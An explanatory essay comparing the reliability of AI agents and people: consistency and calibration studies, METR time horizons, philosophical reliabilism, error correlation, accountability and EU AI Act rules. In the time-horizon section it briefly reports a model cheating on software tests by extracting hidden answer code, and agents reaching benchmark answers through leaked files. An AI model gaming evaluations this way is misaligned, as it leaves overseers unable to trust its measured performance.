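Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents were also more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. Such variation would be a nuisance to a company that has to audit each refund, but useful to a writer who wants new ideas. The researchers accept that consistency is not always desirable and suggest that users leave out measures that don't suit their purpose.

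The consistency measure has changed since the draft, where a mistake in the formula gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed outcomes, and the reported range was 30 to 75 per cent. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses (2*p* − 1)². The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA from a file they had access to or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes. According to Princeton University, the general trend remained after the corrections. However, the draft had made agents look much less consistent than they were.

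### Can models predict their own failures?

Suppose an agent should ask its user a question whenever its guess is more than 25 per cent likely to be wrong. If it is wrong on 20 per cent of errands overall and assumes that rate applies to each one, it will never ask, even when a request is ambiguous and its guess is 60 per cent likely to be wrong.

This agent would be perfectly calibrated, like the doctor who gave every patient the average risk of a fall, but it would lack discrimination, the ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by comparing every task an agent solved with every task it failed and counting how often it was more confident about the solved one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

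Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80 per cent, had a discrimination score of only 0.54. Its combined score, 1 minus the Brier score, was 0.81. If it had answered "80 per cent" after every task, it would have scored

1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84

A user who knew the agent's average success rate would therefore have done slightly better to ignore its stated confidence. The agent with the highest overall reliability had a better discrimination score, 0.75. Its confidence would have helped a user decide which results to check, though about a quarter of the time it would have been higher for a failure than for a success.

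Results also depended on the task. In the airline test, every model was overconfident, and most models' confidence identified failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence identified failures to some extent, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. The airline results are less certain because an agent that solves 80 per cent of 26 tasks fails only about five.

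Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may also be a poor way to find out whether it can detect its own errors. Other methods examine its internal activity or have a second model read the transcript. Rabanser and colleagues asked for a number because ordinary users can't see inside commercial models. Their results show how far users can trust a model's stated confidence, but they don't rule out that the model has better information about its own errors.

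### Reworded requests and broken rules

Most agents coped well when a tool failed or the order of data fields changed, but they were more sensitive to wording. The researchers give the example of one customer who asks for a flight to "NYC departing Friday morning" and another who asks for "New York City, leaving on Friday AM". An agent might book the first flight correctly and get the second wrong. The agent most affected by rewording kept only 76 per cent of its original accuracy.

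Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than in the airline test, perhaps because misreading a GAIA question can start the wrong web search and affect everything that follows. But GPT-4o wrote the reworded versions, imitating the typos and fragments of real users. If it left out a necessary detail, that omission could cause a failure that wasn't due to the agent. It's also unclear how many people would have misread the same messages.

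The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much. To combine frequency with severity, Rabanser and colleagues use

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

where a violation of medium severity counts as 0.5. One agent broke a rule in 6 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and so scored 0.97. That sounds excellent, but at the same rate an airline would have 60 violations in every 1,000 conversations. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The violations themselves are uncertain too, since no one has shown that GPT-4o identifies them as a careful person would.

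Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful because current agents are far from perfect, and two equally accurate but imperfect agents can differ as much as Agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues give this reply, which is sound, to people who object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails would indeed be perfectly consistent, and right to claim complete confidence. In Rabanser and colleagues' opinion, the pattern of failures stops mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work only somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent accuracy.

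### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success declines as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the model is expected to succeed four times in five.

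Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50 per cent horizon, we can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. The smaller *b* is, the further apart the two horizons are.

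| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | About 4 h |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but the 80 per cent horizon grew by only two minutes. Anyone who saw only the 50 per cent figure would have greatly overestimated the progress in dependable work. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which relayed METR's results, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

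According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos Preview, which METR tested on a later set of tasks, then raised the 80 per cent horizon about ninefold. So dependable success can also improve quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. This doesn't contradict Rabanser and colleagues, who tried to separate reliability from accuracy. A model that makes fewer mistakes per hour will finish longer tasks, and METR counts that as a longer horizon.

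If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5, it was less than a tenth. So task length alone doesn't explain its failures, and some short tasks must have been hard for it. But the horizons don't show whether it always failed the same short tasks, like Agent A, or failed each of them some of the time, like Agent B.

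In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that there are no data for 95 or 99 per cent. Extending the curve to 99 per cent would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure can't replace the missing data because it depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. To measure a 99 per cent horizon directly, METR would need many more short tasks and a way to be sure that none of them was faulty.

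The longest horizons are also uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to measure them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored its attempts to cheat. METR (2026) describes how the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which an employer would consider unreliable behaviour.

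METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users. From such data, Naam calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with METR's four hours for Mythos Preview.

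Much of that gap may come from how people estimate time. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the skilled programmers METR uses to time its tasks. Four hours divided by ten is 24 minutes, which is not far from 16. Naam puts the current gap at more than thirtyfold, but he gets this figure by extrapolating METR's results to newer models.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement than on coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people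 at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a model will be on tasks where no program can check its answer.

### What would a comparison with people need?

People typically get more than 90 per cent of GAIA's questions right. That is a human benchmark for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a person would give the same answer if asked the same question five times. For most of the other measures, the evidence on people comes from different tasks.

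| Measure | Evidence on people | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on a repeated case | Examples of occasion noise, as in fingerprint analysis | Experts who repeat the agents' tasks |
| Agreement between decision-makers | Large studies of judges and underwriters | People and agents on the same cases |
| Calibration | Brier scores for forecasters | Confidence ratings from people who do the agents' tasks |
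| Recognising likely failures | Some experts decline questions outside their field | A count of the failures they didn't foresee |
| Stability when requests are reworded | Little | People who answer several versions |
| Severity of mistakes | Records kept differently in each profession | One scale and the same graders |

Time horizons don't fill these gaps, because METR uses people mainly to set the length of each task. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these people were also too few and too unrepresentative. Even perfect human times wouldn't show how often professionals fail at a four-hour task, or whether the same professional would fail again next month.

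*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. This result is useful to an employer, but the standard doesn't show how often employees meet it.

Repeating the airline test with people would be possible but awkward. A clerk would have to handle 26 simulated customers five times each, or 130 conversations. Unlike an agent, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last, a clerk would remember an unusual refund. The researchers would therefore have to change the names and spread the conversations over several weeks.

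Anyone comparing the consistency of people and AI systems also needs to decide whose consistency matters. A customer who rings an airline reaches whichever clerk is free, so the outcome depends on differences between clerks as well as on how each clerk varies from day to day. If the airline replaced all the clerks with one model, only the model's variation between attempts would remain. Comparing that with a single clerk's variation would therefore understate how much the answers customers get from people vary. A fairer comparison would give the same request to several clerks and to several runs of the model, then count how often the answers differed within each group.

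## Does equal accuracy deserve equal trust?

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each make 1,000 decisions about blood thinners for the same patients, and each is right 950 times. Many people would still trust the doctor more. They might say that the machine's mistakes are stranger, that it repeats them everywhere it is used, or that nobody can punish it. Others think this is a double standard. Whether it is one depends on how much a record of being right should count towards trust, and on one philosophical theory it counts for almost everything.

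### Reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He noticed that good ways of forming beliefs, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly lead to the truth, while bad ones, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error. On this view, someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because close views mislead people less often.

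On this theory, called reliabilism, a justified belief can still be false, because a reliable process needn't be perfect. People can also have justified beliefs that they can't defend, such as a fact they learned from excellent evidence they have since forgotten. If the nurses who spotted infections in newborn babies raised few false alarms, their beliefs were justified before they could explain them. By the same reasoning, a patient could be justified in believing a system that nobody understands. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt this view of machine learning, which would explain why so many use systems whose workings they can't see.

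Goldman considered the objection that wishful thinking would be reliable in a world where a benevolent demon made people's wishes come true, yet it hardly seems to justify any belief there. One reply he considered was to count a process's success only in surroundings that nobody has arranged to suit it. A similar problem arises in AI testing when a model's training data contains the exam answers. The model will do very well on the exam, but its score doesn't justify believing its next answer.

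Goldman's theory was about processes inside a person's head. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán adapts it to computers. On his version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Reliability here means a propensity to give true outputs, so a good record is evidence of reliability but isn't the same thing.

Durán thinks we should look for signs of that propensity in many places besides the record. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, sorts these signs into three kinds. Some are technical, such as how engineers collected the data and maintained the code. Others concern the science that the algorithm implements. The rest are social, such as whether experts have debated the system and accepted it. We rely on a microscope for similar reasons. Its makers applied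 the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can reject a bad observation.

Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photographs showed people with no convictions, and about 730 showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The program scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Durán denies that the program's accuracy, however high, justifies believing that a man is a criminal because of his face.

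The conclusion is surely right, but we may not need anything beyond reliability to reach it. This kind of score compares pairs of photographs, one from each group, and counts how often the program rates the criminal's as the more criminal. Durán takes it to mean that the program was right about 95 per cent of the time. Even if the program did label 95 per cent of each group correctly, believing its accusations would be a reliable process only for photographs like these, where two in five people were criminals and about 93 per cent of those it accused would be guilty. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, it would correctly accuse 95 people and wrongly accuse 495, so only 16 per cent of its accusations would be true.

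### Which process, and which cases?

Reliabilists therefore have to specify the process and the cases over which they measure it. Goldman saw this difficulty, known as the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it defeats his theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her process can be described as seeing, which is fairly reliable, as recognising maple leaves, which is more reliable, or as identifying a tree through a solid object (the window glass), which people are generally bad at. All three descriptions are true, and reliabilists cannot judge Smith's belief until they choose one.

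Everyday descriptions don't solve the problem. "A hasty glance" is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not to know how many leaves it has. Narrower descriptions help only up to a point, because the narrowest description fits a single event, which makes the process either 100 per cent reliable or completely unreliable. Conee and Feldman compare the reliabilist's appeal to the "relevant type" of process with the claim that the "suitable type" of horse wins races, which is empty until somebody explains what makes a horse suitable.

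The same problem affects the claim that a machine is as reliable as a doctor. Suppose the 1,000 patients include 100 with a recent head injury:

| Patients | Doctor's correct decisions | AI system's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without a recent head injury | 855 (95%) | 882 (98%) |
| 100 with a recent head injury | 95 (95%) | 68 (68%) |
| All 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The doctor and the system are equally accurate overall, but the 84-year-old woman has good reason to prefer the doctor because she hit her head in one of her falls. A patient with no head injury has some reason to prefer the system, and neither patient is applying a double standard.

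But the woman also lives alone and has a Tuesday appointment, and the records might show a different error rate for each of these groups. Conee and Feldman think the prospects for a principled way of choosing are "worse than bleak". They may be right about a theory meant to cover every possible belief, but a patient or a hospital doesn't need one. The woman could use the narrowest group that has plenty of records and a plausible reason for a different error rate. Patients with head injuries are such a group, but patients seen on Tuesdays are not. Deciding which groups qualify takes judgement in Kant's sense, so even someone who trusts only the record has to use judgement to read it.

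The choice of cases matters especially for machines, because their reliability can change abruptly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, in situations closely linked to the present one, from global reliability, across all or many uses of a method. Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that the two can differ widely. An image classifier they tested recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions, but misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses when the vehicles were rotated. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute.

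Whether such a classifier is reliable depends on its job. A camera at the entrance to a car park will rarely see an overturned bus, but a self-driving car may come across one when a mistake would be dangerous. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in spectacular or unexpected ways in real use. A model that used to work can also fail because the world has changed. Some fraud detectors treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, which made sense until the Covid-19 pandemic began and honest customers started buying it too.

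People's reliability also has limits, like that of the fire commander who has only fought house fires. The remedy is to test people and machines on the cases they will actually meet. But a comparison on written cases can still leave out part of the job. Goldman observed that good reasoning can't be expected to produce truths from false premises, so he judged reasoning by how often its conclusions are true when its premises are true. A test in which a doctor and a machine read the same accurate chart measures only this conditional reliability. If a real chart omits the blow to the head, both may reason perfectly and still be wrong, unless one of them thinks to ask the patient about her falls.

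### Strange errors

Suppose a hospital has done all this, and the doctor and the machine still have the same error rate. Some philosophers argue that the machine's answer should carry less weight even then, because its errors may be strange, meaning that no competent person would make them. Often people can't see what triggered a strange error. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Strange errors also occur with unaltered pictures, as when another classifier labelled a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel as a banana.

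Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, imagined a man called Roger who sorts photographs by whether they show a cube. Roger is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such an absurd mistake would make us doubt that Roger's other beliefs about cubes were justified, even though it barely changed his accuracy.

An error rate measures how often mistakes happen, but not what kind they are. If a radiologist is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, we can still guess a good deal about her mistakes, because we make similar ones ourselves. She probably misses faint tumours, confuses diseases that look alike, and does worse when she is tired. If a machine has the same error rate, we can infer very little from it about how the machine fails. A hospital may therefore know less about the risk of using the machine, even with equally good statistics about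 both.

This is a strong reason to study a machine's errors closely before using it, but a weaker reason to prefer the radiologist. Strange errors are not necessarily harmful, and absurd ones are often the easiest to catch. A nurse who sees a harmless mole labelled as a hippopotamus will take another picture, but a patient could die if the system labels a melanoma as a harmless mole, which is a mistake a doctor might also make.

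However, someone has to be looking to catch an absurd error, and there may be nobody watching when an AI agent reads a chart and sends a prescription overnight. Supervisors know roughly when to check a person's work, such as at the end of a long shift or when a case is unusual, but they have no such guide if a machine fails on cases that look ordinary to them. Strange errors therefore make supervision harder, and a hospital that plans to rely on supervision should ask for better evidence about the machine than about the doctor.

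Humphreys suggested accepting only models whose mistakes stay within an agreed distance from the truth, set by scientists. But no finite number of tests can prove that a model will never exceed that limit. The rule could also lead to more mistakes. Suppose one system makes 50 ordinary mistakes in 1,000 cases, and another makes nine ordinary ones and one strange one that exceeds the limit. The rule would choose the first system, which makes 40 more mistakes. That would be sensible only if the strange mistake were extraordinarily harmful.

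People also make strange errors that a simple measuring tool would avoid. Two lines of equal length look unequal to us if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. We don't distrust eyewitnesses because of this, since we have long known about such illusions and know roughly when they occur. As researchers learn more about machines' errors, some of those may also stop seeming strange. The most famous examples come from old classifiers. Current AI agents still have a milder version of the problem, because a harmless change in the wording of a request can make them fail, though usually in ordinary ways.

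### Shared errors

A single model can make decisions for thousands of hospitals, so a flaw in it could affect them all. Suppose a process has an error rate of 2 per cent and makes 1,000 decisions. If 1,000 independent judges make one decision each, they will make about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

so the total will usually be between 11 and 29. If the errors are completely shared, there is a 98 per cent chance of no errors at all and a 2 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is 140.

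Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, *n* the number of decisions and *p* the error rate. Then

standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

| Correlation between errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 14.7 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread in the number of errors, but it would be almost impossible to notice in a handful of decisions. Testing accuracy alone would not reveal it either, because the average number of errors is the same in every row.

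Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 2 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given good applicant is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use the same model and give it the same information, the chance may be close to 2 per cent, because an applicant wrongly refused by one bank would probably be refused by the others.

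Using models from different companies may help less than we would hope, because the more accurate models tended to share errors in the study of more than 350 models. Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8 per cent of the time, since 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988. If they always make the same errors, an answer they agree on is still right only 90 per cent of the time.

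There are good reasons to ask more of a widely used model than of one doctor, but doctors' errors aren't always independent. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and if a national guideline gives the wrong dose, thousands of them may prescribe it. A model, for its part, doesn't make the same mistake in every case, because patients differ. To find out whether doctors or models share more errors, researchers would have to give the same cases to several of each and count how often those in each group were wrong on the same case.

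One advantage of shared errors is that they can be easier to notice and correct. When one model makes the same mistake 1,000 times, somebody will probably spot the pattern, and the developer may be able to fix it everywhere at once. Nobody may ever notice the mistakes of 20 doctors who each get something different wrong, and correcting one doctor doesn't correct the other 19. But easier correction helps little if the mistake kills people before anyone sees the pattern. Shared errors are therefore less dangerous for a lender that can reopen its decisions than for a hospital that can't.

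### Who answers for a mistake?

A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness may lose her licence, but a model can't be penalised in this way. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, explain why this difference seems to matter. They define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers variously identify as responsibility, commitment or goodwill. If a car doesn't start, its owner is disappointed, but most of us would think it silly to demand an apology from it. We feel betrayed and expect an apology when a friend reveals a secret, because we were counting on her to care about us.

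On this definition, equal accuracy could deserve equal reliance without deserving equal trust. That fits how people talk, but a patient might ask how the extra factor benefits her. If goodwill or fear of losing a licence makes a doctor more careful, the doctor's lower error rate should already reflect it. Giving the doctor credit for both the lower error rate and the carefulness that produced it counts the same thing twice.

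The extra factor would still matter in situations that nobody measured. A doctor who cares about the woman may telephone her the next day or notice that the usual form doesn't suit her. If the hospital counts only prescriptions, it won't record either of these. The hospital should measure more of what doctors do, but it can't measure everything, so a patient may reasonably take a doctor's commitment as evidence about the work that isn't measured.

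Penalties also serve purposes other than preventing errors. An injured patient wants an explanation, compensation and perhaps to see someone punished. Companies and hospitals can provide the first two, and a court can make them pay even though it can't fine a model. But it is hard to decide which of them should pay, because one company may have built the model, another may have adapted it for medicine, and a hospital may have ignored the instructions. Strange errors make this harder, because we usually blame people only for harm they could have foreseen. A developer may be unable to foresee a particular strange error, but it knows that such errors happen and can fairly be blamed for ignoring the risk or hiding it from patients.

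One solution is to compensate patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. This would address the financial harm but leave what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which the victim wants someone to be punished but no one deserves it. How serious that gap is depends on what we think punishment is for.

People are also held accountable less consistently than the comparison suggests. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her, and the licensing system that was supposed to protect them had failed. Judges also usually face no penalty for giving a robber several more years than a colleague would have given.

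Machines face no penalty for their mistakes, which is a good reason to require that a named person or company be responsible for each system and able to pay for the harm it does. It isn't obviously a reason to require a lower error rate from machines than from people. If a machine and a doctor harm the same number of patients equally badly, and the patients are equally well compensated, it is hard to see why the machine should have to make fewer mistakes.

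### Must a machine explain itself?

People often accept a doctor's decision if she gives sensible reasons, but reject a machine's because nobody can see how it works. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, describes a dispute about whether this is fair. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that much proposed regulation would demand more transparency from AI than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may be a double standard, but that it is appropriate to hold AI to the higher standard.

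Ross thinks both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. They compare AI with ordinary people making ordinary decisions, who can usually explain themselves to most others, whereas experts often can't. A doctor's reasoning would be fully transparent only to a patient with something like the doctor's training. We still rely on weather forecasters, structural engineers and epidemiologists, and Ross argues that doing so is reasonable and ethical. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a lay person who can't carry out an inquiry, or even assess its evidence, can still have good reasons to believe the expert who carried it out.

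The comparison is a good argument against rejecting AI simply because it is opaque. But Ross points out that patients who defer to doctors also rely on institutions that train and certify experts and can remove their credentials, and on other experts who can check the work. Society has had a long time to learn which of these institutions deserve its confidence, but little time to learn which ways of certifying AI do.

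Ross suggests that we might measure a model's history in epochs, which are passes through its training data, instead of years. That seems a poor substitute. A medical student who reads the same textbook a thousand times has not had a thousand years of experience with patients. An expert's long career is informative because other people have seen the results.

Ross also sets conditions for using an opaque system where its decisions could do harm. Nobody should use one if a transparent process could do the task equally well, and the benefits should outweigh the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Ross concedes that these conditions would rule out many systems already in use. They are less of a double standard than they may appear, since most patients choosing between two equally good doctors would also prefer the one who explains things.

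Explanations matter most when a decision could rest on unacceptable grounds, because an error rate doesn't show what a decision was based on. Durán and Pozzi describe a classifier that labelled a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. Datta, Sen and Zick measured how much each fact about him had influenced the result, and found that it depended mainly on his education, marital status and relationships rather than his origins. The man might still think the result unfair, but he would know which factors to dispute.

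Durán and Pozzi warn that explanations of this kind need checking too. Developers often explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. The simple model may leave out something important, or its makers may have designed it to make the company that sells the system look good. If we build a third model to check the second, we will need a fourth to check the third. This resembles Kant's regress of rules and ends in a similar way, when somebody has to accept an explanation without a further one to support it.

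Human explanations are no safer, since a person can decide first and invent the reasons afterwards. But a researcher can test whether a man's birthplace affected a model's decision by changing the birthplace, running the model again and repeating this thousands of times. No one can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed, so it is fair to demand this test only of machines. A hospital that used a model without this test would be ignoring evidence it could easily have had.

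### How people actually decide whom to trust

Psychologists have found that people's trust in a machine often depends on things other than how much trust it deserves. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than the human forecaster.

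*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, found what looks like the opposite. People made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

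The two results are compatible. Logg and her colleagues' participants mostly had no chance to see the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst and his colleagues studied people who had seen an algorithm fail. Many of us seem to expect near-perfection from machines and lose faith quickly when they make mistakes. That reaction could be reasonable after a strange mistake, such as mistaking a cube for a hippopotamus, because even one may reveal a flaw that many correct answers had hidden. But the mistakes in the forecasting experiments were the ordinary kind every forecaster makes, and people who abandoned the algorithm, which was the better forecaster, could expect to earn less.

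People can also trust a machine more on tasks where it is less accurate. Chiang and Yin (2021) studied people who used a model to predict house prices. The model was better than people at pricing the kinds of houses it had learned from and worse at pricing other kinds. Users who didn't know how such models work relied on it more for the unfamiliar houses. They were less sure of their own guesses for those houses, which may have made relying on the model seem sensible.

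Language models add another difficulty, because they can make any answer sound well founded. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from several models, which developers have since replaced, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations also made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

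## How reliable must a person or a machine be?

A hospital that wants a machine to make decisions about blood thinners has to decide how many mistakes it will accept, and how harmful they can be. A simple rule combines the two:

expected loss per decision = error rate × average harm per error

In an invented example, a doctor makes the wrong decision in 5 per cent of cases, and each mistake does 10 units of harm. A machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. Most of its mistakes also do 10 units of harm, but a few do 200.

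| Decision-maker | Error rate | Average harm per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Machine, if 1 error in 20 is severe | 2% | 19.5 | 0.39 |
| Machine, if 1 error in 10 is severe | 2% | 29 | 0.58 |

The machine always makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the doctor, but it does more harm if 1 in 10 of its mistakes is severe. The two do equal harm when just under 8 per cent of the machine's mistakes are severe.

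The hospital would struggle to tell which side of that threshold its machine was on. In 1,000 decisions, it should expect one severe error if 1 in 20 errors is severe, and two if 1 in 10 is. But by chance, the safer machine would make two or more severe errors in about a quarter of such trials, and the more dangerous one would make none or one in about 40 per cent of them. A trial large enough to measure the error rate can therefore be much too small to measure the loss those errors cause.

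The rule also counts one harm of 200 units the same as twenty harms of 10 units. A hospital that thinks a death is worse than any number of unnecessary blood tests needs a separate limit on deaths.

### Better than whom?

Expected loss shows which of two decision-makers does less harm, but the hospital still has to choose what to compare the machine with. It could use the average doctor, the best available doctor or what happens to patients now. It could also set a fixed limit on errors, regardless of how well people perform.

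Comparing a machine with the average doctor can mislead. Suppose half the hospital's doctors are wrong in 2 per cent of cases and half in 8 per cent, so the average is 5 per cent. A machine is wrong in 4 per cent, and all errors are equally harmful. Replacing every doctor with the machine would reduce the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent, but it would double the risk for patients of the better doctors. Replacing only the weaker half would reduce the overall rate to 3 per cent.

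Requiring the machine to match the best doctor makes sense only for patients who can get an appointment with her. If she has none free, the requirement leaves other patients with a colleague who makes twice as many mistakes as the machine.

A hospital deciding whether to switch to a machine should usually compare it with present practice, including any delays. But present practice may be very bad, and a machine could then pass by being only slightly better. The hospital can address this by raising the standard as practice improves, so that the next machine has to beat the current one.

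Fixed ceilings are common where a failure could kill many people at once. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as roughly one per billion flight hours. But a ceiling that applies only to machines can lead to more deaths. If the hospital allowed no machine with an error rate above 1 per cent, it would reject the machine that is wrong in 4 per cent of cases and keep the doctors who are wrong in 8 per cent. A sensible policy might judge ordinary mistakes against present practice and add a fixed ceiling for disasters.

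### Licences and failure rates

We usually judge people by their training and the care they take, rather than by an error rate, which is what engineers look at when they certify a machine. Doctors train, pass exams and get a licence, and after that courts consider whether they took due care. Under the test that English courts adopted in the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did. Whether a surgeon has met the standard therefore depends on how she treated the patient, not on whether the patient recovered.

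One reason for the difference is that an individual person's reliability is hard to measure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, equates 270 million miles with 300 human lifetimes of driving, or 900,000 miles each. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that researchers have used for American drivers, about one lifetime in a hundred would involve a death, so a driver's death-free record is almost no evidence of how safe she is. An examiner watches her drive for half an hour and assumes that someone who can do this, and doesn't want to die, will cope with most roads. That assumption is reasonable because people are so alike, but it would be reckless to assume the same of a machine that might make strange errors.

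People should be measured too where they make many similar decisions and someone can check the results. But if reviewers check 200 of a doctor's decisions a year and her true error rate is 5 per cent, they may easily find anything from 4 to 16 errors, or 2 to 8 per cent. A ranking of doctors based on such figures would mostly reflect luck and could tempt them to refuse the most difficult patients. If the hospital has 50 such doctors and pools their results, the range narrows to between about 4.6 and 5.4 per cent. The hospital needs the pooled figure because it can't require a machine to be as good as its doctors without knowing how good they are.

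Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The article doesn't set a minimum level or say what a system should be compared with, so a company could comply without showing that its system is better than a person.

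Article 14 is about human oversight. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* summarises it as requiring that a designated person can oversee, question and override the system's output. Article 14 also requires the system's design to help that person understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and stop it if necessary.

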